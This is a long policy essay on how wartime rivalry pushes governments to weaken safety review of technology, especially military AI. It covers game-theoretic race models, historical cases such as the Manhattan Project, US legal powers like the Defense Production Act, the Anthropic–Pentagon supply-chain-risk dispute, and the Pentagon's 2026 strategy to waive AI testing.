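A government that orders a bomber before testing it, or gives soldiers an unapproved pill, weighs the danger of the technology against the danger of the enemy. In peacetime, a government that falls behind a rival usually loses money and prestige. In a war it may lose a battle or the country's independence, so a technology that looked too dangerous a year earlier can seem worth having. The Pentagon applied this reasoning in its January 2026 AI strategy, which ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

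The argument is easier to test in formal terms. Suppose two governments are racing to field the same technology. Count a safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0. If the rival wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 minus "enmity", which runs from 0 (the government does not mind who wins) to 1 (the rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Then:

*expected value = chance of winning × own safety + chance of losing × rival's safety × (1 − enmity)*

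A government has more reason to accept risk in wartime because losing to an enemy is worse than losing to a mild competitor, even when the technology is equally dangerous. Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a race for a technology, and each has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. One side could raise its chance of winning to 70% by cutting its safety to 80%. For that side, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 minus its enmity toward the rival. Against a mild competitor, with enmity of 0.2, the cut lowers the expected value from 0.81 to 0.78. Against a wartime enemy, with enmity of 0.9, the same cut raises it from 0.50 to 0.59.

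*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient." By this measure, a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues always loses security. But the formula doesn't count disasters as a loss of security, so it largely assumes that pausing makes a country less secure.

### The race model

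*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rival teams would respond to each other in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so the model assumes that precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins the race. It then either succeeds, with a probability equal to its safety level, or causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

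Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety below *s* minus the lead, so winning is worth at most *s − lead* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s × (1 − enmity)*. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as:

*s × (1 − enmity) ≥ s − lead*

This simplifies to *s ≤ lead ÷ enmity*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, which gives the rule that Armstrong and colleagues state:

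*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.6 to it (0.8 × 0.75), so it has no reason to gamble. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader is as far ahead as before, but it cuts its precautions because the laggard now gets nothing from the leader's success and would take almost any gamble to overtake. Even a leader that did not much fear losing would have to respond to a desperate rival.

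An enmity of 1, at which a state considers defeat by a rival as bad as catastrophe, is an extreme case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls it unrealistic to equate defeat with nuclear war or losing control of AI, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. Arthur Compton likewise thought defeat would be better than igniting the atmosphere.

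The model also covers the number of teams and what they know. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for teams with enmity of 1, each with a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
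| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat many opponents than one.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities adds danger because it lets a team that sees a rival close behind tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. When enmity is lower, however, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

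### Luck and waiting

In this race the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a "decisiveness" parameter that measures how reliably the better performer wins. In its formula, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 88% when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results converge on the lead-divided-by-enmity rule. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful.

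Luck also changes how information affects risk. In the main example, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, open knowledge is safer, because a side that learns its rival is far away competes less, and this lowers the risk more than learning that the rival is close raises it. If the loser also gets to test its version, the overall risk rises.

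Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as a technology matures. They say physicists published their work on fission while the bomb was uncertain, and that secrecy and haste followed once it looked achievable. This fits the history only in part, because Szilard was already asking for secrecy in early 1939, when the bomb was still very uncertain and no government was yet deciding how fast to build one.

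*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each side's knowledge grows by chance. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance of winning, does not deploy until it catches up. A very hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning deploys early, before it understands the risks. A race with a very hostile laggard becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency.

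Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both sides deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both can wait until the side that is behind catches up, and then deploy only cautious versions. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never increases the danger.

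The states in this model can wait as long as they like. A government at war has much less freedom to wait, because a weapon that arrives after the surrender can't be used in the war. This gives the government a reason to hurry even when no rival is building the same weapon.

### Could a bad enough disaster stop the race?

In the original model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory at the maximum enmity of 1. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow it to be far worse. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and find that pausing becomes each state's best choice if it considers the catastrophe bad enough. Otherwise, nearly equal rivals still race.

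Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race already under way. He assumes that second place is worth almost nothing and that either side's failure would ruin both. Waiting then offers no protection, since the rival may cause the same disaster. The loss from ruin cancels out when a government compares racing with waiting, so increasing that loss deters nobody.

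The main disagreement is whether one side's restraint would lead the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if the other does. Countries at war with each other have few ways to build that trust.

### Changing the assumptions

The 80% chance of disaster in the worked example depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and repeats the calculation, with the lead kept at 0.2 and enmity at 1.

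| Assumption | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.2 | 80% |
| Safety work slows a team half as much | 0.4 | 60% |
| A disaster harms only the side that causes it | 0.6 | 40% |
| A reviewer holds both sides to at least 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| A reviewer holds only the leader to at least 0.8 | Just under 0.6, and the laggard wins | Just over 40% |

**Safety can improve performance.** The original model subtracts every unit of safety from a team's score, but some reviews test whether a technology works. The Army would have had a better rifle in Vietnam if it had tested the M16 with the powder soldiers would use. Stafford and colleagues allow for this by treating a weapon that does not work as a separate outcome from a disaster. When a check adds more performance than the team loses to the delay, the team no longer has to choose between safety and speed.

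Other checks can make weapons harder to use when they are needed. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and they could not reach him, even though he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Locks that require a secret code to fire a warhead involve the same trade-off. A government at war therefore has good reason to keep the checks that make its weapons work and to drop those that protect only bystanders. The Manhattan Project did much the same when it made the Oak Ridge plant safer but did not warn the ranchers near the Trinity test site.

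**The side that causes a disaster may suffer most of it.** *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the original model assumes a disaster affects every team equally. That assumption fits a disaster such as igniting the atmosphere, but contaminated vaccine made American soldiers ill, and engine fires killed the B-29's own crews. If the leader's disaster left the laggard as well off as a victory would, the laggard would have less reason to overtake a reckless leader. The leader's safety would then be *(1 + lead) ÷ (1 + enmity)*, or 0.6 in the example. A real rival would usually gain less than that, so the leader's safety would be lower.

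Tan likewise finds that a state is deterred by harm it would bear alone, but not by harm it would share with others. Even so, Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold when a disaster mainly harms the state responsible, because the fear of losing is enough to make states hurry.

Treating "the side" as a single actor also obscures who gets hurt. The doctors who approved the plutonium injections did not receive them. If victims cannot make the people in charge take their losses into account, a disaster may do those people almost no harm, and they will take more risk than the model predicts.

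Each team in the model acts as a single decision-maker, with no regulator, legislature, press or court. A reader in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding a government regulator, and the last two rows of the table show what one might do. If a reviewer holds both sides to a minimum safety level of 0.8, the laggard cannot cut safety enough to overtake, and the leader can choose complete safety without losing. If the reviewer binds only the leader, the laggard wins. The risk of disaster still falls by half, but the leader's government loses the race, which explains why officials resent a review that the enemy does not have to pass.

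In the model, each team knows its own safety level, but real governments often learn theirs only when reviewers check. A government that suspends review may therefore take a much larger risk than it intended.

### Misjudging the rival

The formula uses the actual lead, but governments act on the lead they think they have. The founders of the Manhattan Project thought Germany might be ahead of them. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to a bomb.

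In June 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, concluded from talks with physicists that they could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany continued with modest reactor research. The American Army set up the Manhattan District that summer. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos soon after, but nearly everyone else stayed. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail.

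In the model, with enmity at 1, a government that believes its lead is 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2. If its true lead is 1 or more, it could have been completely safe and still won. The founders' mistake was reasonable in 1939, because assuming that Germany would fail would have been reckless. By the end of 1944 the government had much better information, but the project did not slow down.

The United States also overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might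 have prevented this build-up by credibly sharing how few missiles it had. Governments also underestimate their rivals, as the United States did with Soviet progress on satellites until Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957.

A rival's AI is also hard to judge. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists how to measure the American lead among its open research questions.

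### What history would support the model?

If the race model is broadly right, officials will cut safety checks most when a hostile rival seems close, starting with the slowest checks, and restore them once the rival falls behind or surrenders. Fields without a rival will keep their checks throughout. Evidence against the model would include cuts that followed budget fights or old grudges, cuts that continued after the rival had gone, or governments tightening slow checks in the middle of a war.

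The B-29 case supports the model only in part. The Army kept producing the bomber after a fatal crash, as the model predicts, but it was hurrying to use the bomber before the war ended, and Japan was not close to building an equivalent. The penicillin case is evidence against the model unless batch testing made the drug more useful to the Army, which it probably did. That explanation requires separate evidence that the testing was worth the delay, because otherwise the model could explain both stricter and looser review.

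The Trinity test is harder to explain with the model. Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier and Japan had no serious prospect of building a bomb, so the United States had no close rival. The war with Japan may explain the haste and secrecy before the test, but not the government's silence towards residents after the bomb became public.

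## What legal powers let a government set review aside?

Officials who think a war justifies more risk still need legal authority to drop a check that someone else imposed. American presidents could try several powers, hardly any of which require a war. Congress created emergency use authorization for medical products, with conditions, but has written no equivalent for AI. A president who wanted to hurry or redirect an AI developer would therefore have to rely on laws meant for steel, uranium and government purchasing.

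### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I lets the president make a company accept a federal order and fill it before anyone else's. He only has to judge the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", the statutory wording quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The act's definition of national defense covers energy, space and critical infrastructure as well as weapons, so presidents have often used it in peacetime. Deliberate disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

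A priority order does not suspend safety law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government gave vaccine contracts priority, but the manufacturers still had to satisfy the FDA. AI developers have far fewer safety laws to satisfy, so if the Pentagon ordered a model by a fixed date, the company might have to cut short tests that only its own policy required.

In the 1960s the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide for use in Vietnam, to a formula it specified. The product contained dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled for $180 million in 1984. The companies asked the government to repay them, and the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). The act protects companies from damages for obeying an order, but the manufacturers had settled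 before a trial could test their defences. That protection makes reluctant suppliers more willing to cooperate, but it also weakens the fear of lawsuits, which is one reason companies test their products.

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. A wartime president might use it to reserve computer chips or data centres for military work, which would leave less computing power for other uses, including safety research. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get what it needs without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service applies this requirement to all of Title I, but the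 statute's wording is narrower, so an order for a company's AI service would probably not need a scarcity finding.

Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president therefore cannot use the act to seize a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

### Demanding information

A separate provision lets the president demand any information he needs to administer the act. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used it in an executive order on AI that told companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports. This was the first time the federal government had compelled developers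 to hand over safety test results.

The act normally requires officials to keep such information confidential, so the reports informed government reviewers but not the public. Critics also doubted that Congress had meant a law about industrial capacity to cover the safety of software. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and Trump revoked Biden's order the following January. A later president could revive the demands without new legislation if the act is in force.

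### Is the act in force in late 2026?

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from early August, would move the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the resulting stopgap act on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Unless Congress dropped that clause before the final vote, the president has the powers until 11 December. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists government funding and several other major laws that expire on the same day.

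The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies four permanent sections that would remain in force if the act lapsed. One is the protection from damages. Another lets companies make government-sponsored agreements with each other without breaking competition law. AI developers might use it to agree on shared precautions.

The Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act during the Iran war mainly for energy. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports a $150 million plan to increase fuel production after the war raised oil prices. Industry experts expected it to have little effect on prices.

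A bill to renew the act until 2031 passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no matching bill by August. The House bill would limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, and raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would also let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill does not define "relevant". If a court read the word broadly, the president could waive safety rules directly, which the current act does not allow.

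### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company did not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

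Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language in all contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on AI surveillance and on weapons controlled by AI alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons alone. He also thought the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since AI can combine scattered data that the government buys legally into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they planned neither use, and that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out.

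On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

Hegseth did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat, so no court has ruled on it. Whether an order would have survived a legal challenge would have depended on what it required. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms and that it had never sold a version of Claude without them. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means things like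 price and delivery, or it could have rewritten the regulations. An order to retrain the model would have been harder to defend because Anthropic would have had to create a new product, and the company could also have objected on free speech grounds.

Instead the government used purchasing law. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The same night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected similar principles on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it allowed all lawful uses.

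Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on defense contractors doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Yet the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

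### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate its systems. The law at issue in California refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the one before the federal appeals court in Washington refers to "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, and in August she held that designation unlawful. She described the government's evidence as "slim". She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

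The Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". The dispute began before the war, but the court cited the war as a reason to leave the designation in place. A judge showed similar caution in January 1991, when he dismissed the challenge to the use of unapproved drugs in the Gulf War.

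On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report.

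The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, though other agencies may still buy it under this ruling. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel delayed its decision from taking effect, but the designation had stayed in force since March. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

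The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about limits on how Claude could be used, and neither side was asking to stop the Pentagon from testing it. Anthropic's limits ruled out certain jobs whatever the test results. Testing was still relevant because Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons rested partly on a judgment about reliability, which testers could check. A customer who wants a model for any lawful use can still insist on thorough tests first.

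The ruling could nevertheless affect safety measures inside models. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Every major American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making nerve agents. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could exclude another developer if it reasonably feared that such refusals would block authorized work. Companies that want military contracts now have an incentive to sell the Pentagon models that refuse fewer requests. Henderson's reading would reduce that incentive because it distinguishes openly declared restrictions from hidden ones.

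### Secret from creation

Secrecy law can let safety tests continue but stop outsiders from seeing the results. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They normally can't classify a company's own AI research, but they could classify what a government centre learns by testing the company's model. The order also forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, as officials once did with the plutonium injections. A president can change that rule without Congress's approval because it is part of an executive order.

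The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines "Restricted Data" as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without any official having to classify it. Even a bomb design that a physicist worked out at home from published books would be Restricted Data. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States can bring up to ten years in prison.

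In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March because he thought that wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The appeals court had not yet ruled, so it remains unclear whether the government can constitutionally treat private people's ideas as secret from the moment they are conceived.

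The act already affects one part of AI safety testing. A developer testing whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs questions and correct answers that are Restricted Data. In 2024 Anthropic said it was working on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Government experts with clearances can do this work, but independent scientists without them cannot check it. This secrecy is sensible for bomb designs, but it would be much harder to justify for tests of a model's general tendency to deceive its users.

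The act does not cover AI research in general. Congress would have to define AI research to make it born secret, and a useful definition would be difficult to write because the same method can improve a translation program or a weapon. In 1946 the government owned nearly all the relevant nuclear facilities and employed most of the experts, whereas AI researchers work in many companies and universities around the world.

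### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a private invention secret once someone applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor not to disclose the invention. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. An order normally lasts a year and officials can renew it, but one issued in wartime lasts until a year after hostilities end. Inventors can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

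The United States had used the same method on a larger scale during the Second World War. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, the economist Daniel Gross (2019) studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret, many of them for radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The policy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but affected firms moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross also found less commercial use of the secret inventions and less later work building on them. He measured innovation rather than safety, but scientists who cannot build on an invention are also less able to find its faults.

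Patent secrecy orders would probably have little effect on AI research today. Companies protect their most valuable methods as trade secrets, and academics usually publish without applying for a patent. An order can bind an inventor only after an application, and it cannot cover a model's weights. In 1978 the government issued a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer science professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida protested publicly, and officials withdrew the order within months. Many cryptographers then voluntarily agreed to show their papers to the National Security Agency before publication, much as physicists had done with Breit's committee.

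### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. The Supreme Court suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a government at war might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the court allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of that war, because the government had not shown enough reason to stop them. An independent researcher who found a dangerous flaw in an AI model would therefore have strong protection, unless publishing it would cause something like the immediate danger that printing sailing dates would pose to troop ships.

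People who accept secrecy as a condition of their work have much less legal protection when they publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for approval, even though the government conceded in that case that his book contained no classified information. An AI engineer with a security clearance would be in a similar position. A war that moved more AI work into classified contracts would restrict what more researchers could publish, without any change in the law.

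The First Amendment also protects companies that choose not to speak. It stops the government from suppressing a system card but does not require a developer to publish one, and developers could use it to challenge disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies, finding that the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A state should find it easier to defend a law that requires factual reports about safety tests.

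### Military exemptions in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act has exempted military AI from the start, so a member government would not need a wartime waiver. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The act does apply if a contractor later sells a military system to a city police force for ordinary policing.

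The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells the same frontier model to the public and to an army is still covered. The exemption, in Article 2(3), also refers to AI systems and not to the general-purpose models they are built on, which have separate rules. European regulators could therefore still demand safety tests of the model but could not inspect the targeting software that an army built with it. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must separately check whether a new weapon would break international law, but they carry out that review themselves and rarely publish it.

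The AI Act also allows exceptions for civilian systems. Article 46 lets national authorities approve a high-risk system for a limited time before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, police can start using a system and ask for permission afterwards. If the authorities refuse, the police must stop using it at once and discard the results. This resembles emergency use authorization more than Article 2(3) does, because someone outside the police still decides whether the system can be used, and it can be withdrawn.

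The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence. Governments also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect human rights law. A government can therefore join without accepting any outside check on its army's AI.

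American state laws have to accommodate the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a federal agency could set aside a state duty by writing a contrary term into the contract. Developers may remove passages from their published documents to protect national security, but they have to describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

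As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. Illinois requires the yearly outside audit described earlier. The Constitution limits all three states, since a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. Illinois could require an audit of a company that also works for the Pentagon, but not of the Pentagon's own use of a model.

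Federal contractors have a further protection in court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. It ruled that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about. The last condition gives manufacturers a good reason to disclose hazards to the government, but not to anyone else.

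### Limits on the president

In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he feared would cut off steel for the Korean War. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Five years earlier, Congress had rejected a general power to seize factories in labour disputes, and the majority held that a president could not create that power himself, even during a war. Sawyer returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

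Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been more influential than the majority's. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. A priority order for an AI service that a company already sells would be in the strongest position, and an order to ignore a safety duty that Congress had imposed would be in the weakest. Most AI safety review is in the uncertain middle because Congress has said so little about it. The courts have sometimes sided with presidents in such cases, as in 1981, when the Supreme Court upheld the settlement that ended the Iran hostage crisis.

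*Youngstown* protects only rules that a president lacks the authority to change. The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board, for example, can waive non-statutory requirements but not acts of Congress. The table applies the same distinction to checks on weapons and AI.

| Check | Source of the rule | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons test office's annual report to Congress | Statute | Congress |
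| The number of staff in that office | Defense secretary's order | The defense secretary |
| A supplier's right to reject some priority orders | Commerce Department regulation | The department, by changing the regulation |
| The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment | Executive order | The president |
| Federal tests of frontier models before release | Executive Order 14409 and voluntary agreements | The president, the testing centre or the developer |
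| A large developer's duty to publish its safety plans in California | State statute | State legislators, or Congress by overriding them |
| A developer's promise to test a model before release | Company policy | The developer |

The federal government had two checks on frontier models in 2024, compulsory reports and voluntary tests, and neither came from an AI safety statute. One president could create them and the next could end them, whether or not the country was at war.

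Even a statutory duty depends on someone being able to enforce it. The soldiers who stopped compulsory anthrax vaccination in 2004 could sue because the Pentagon was about to inject them. Someone who only wants to read the test office's old reports has a weaker claim, since federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show a personal injury. Congress can withhold funding or call witnesses, and it sometimes gives citizens a right to sue. The Freedom of Information Act, for example, lets people sue for government records without showing how the secrecy has harmed them. But it exempts classified information and trade secrets, which would cover much of what the government learns from testing a frontier model.

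## What has happened to the testing of military AI in current wars?

Congress has written very little law on how the Pentagon must test AI. Most of the rules are the Pentagon's own, so the defense secretary can change them with a memorandum. Pete Hegseth did that on 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the United States attacked Iran. In a new AI strategy, he told officials to judge risks "as if we were at war".

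### The strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon published the strategy as Department of War (2026), using the administration's name for the department. Hegseth described military AI as a race that the faster side wins, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. His examples of obstacles included testing, evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and the security approvals needed to run software on a military network.

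The board can waive most AI testing requirements, because the law on operational tests applies to major weapons and most AI software costs too little to count as one. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for realistic testing and requires senior officials to review some weapons before anyone builds or fields them, but it is also a department rule, so the board can waive it. The directive already allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in an urgent military need. The January strategy does not require the board to meet set criteria before granting a waiver, give the waiver an end date, or tell the public.

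Hegseth explained the policy three days later in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated obstacles such as testing as "operational risks" and added, "we are blowing up these barriers." The law firm Holland & Knight told defense contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* to expect less time for testing and authorization.

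The Pentagon can build on the general hazard tests that developers usually run before releasing a model. But developers cannot easily test how the model handles secret intelligence, or how far a tired officer will trust its answers. Automated accuracy tests may take only days, but watching units use a model in realistic exercises takes much longer, and testers would have to repeat the exercises for each new version. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon's older AI did one task and stayed the same, whereas a language model does many tasks and changes constantly. They think the 30-day limit could defeat its own purpose, because troops will avoid a model if nobody has found out where it fails.

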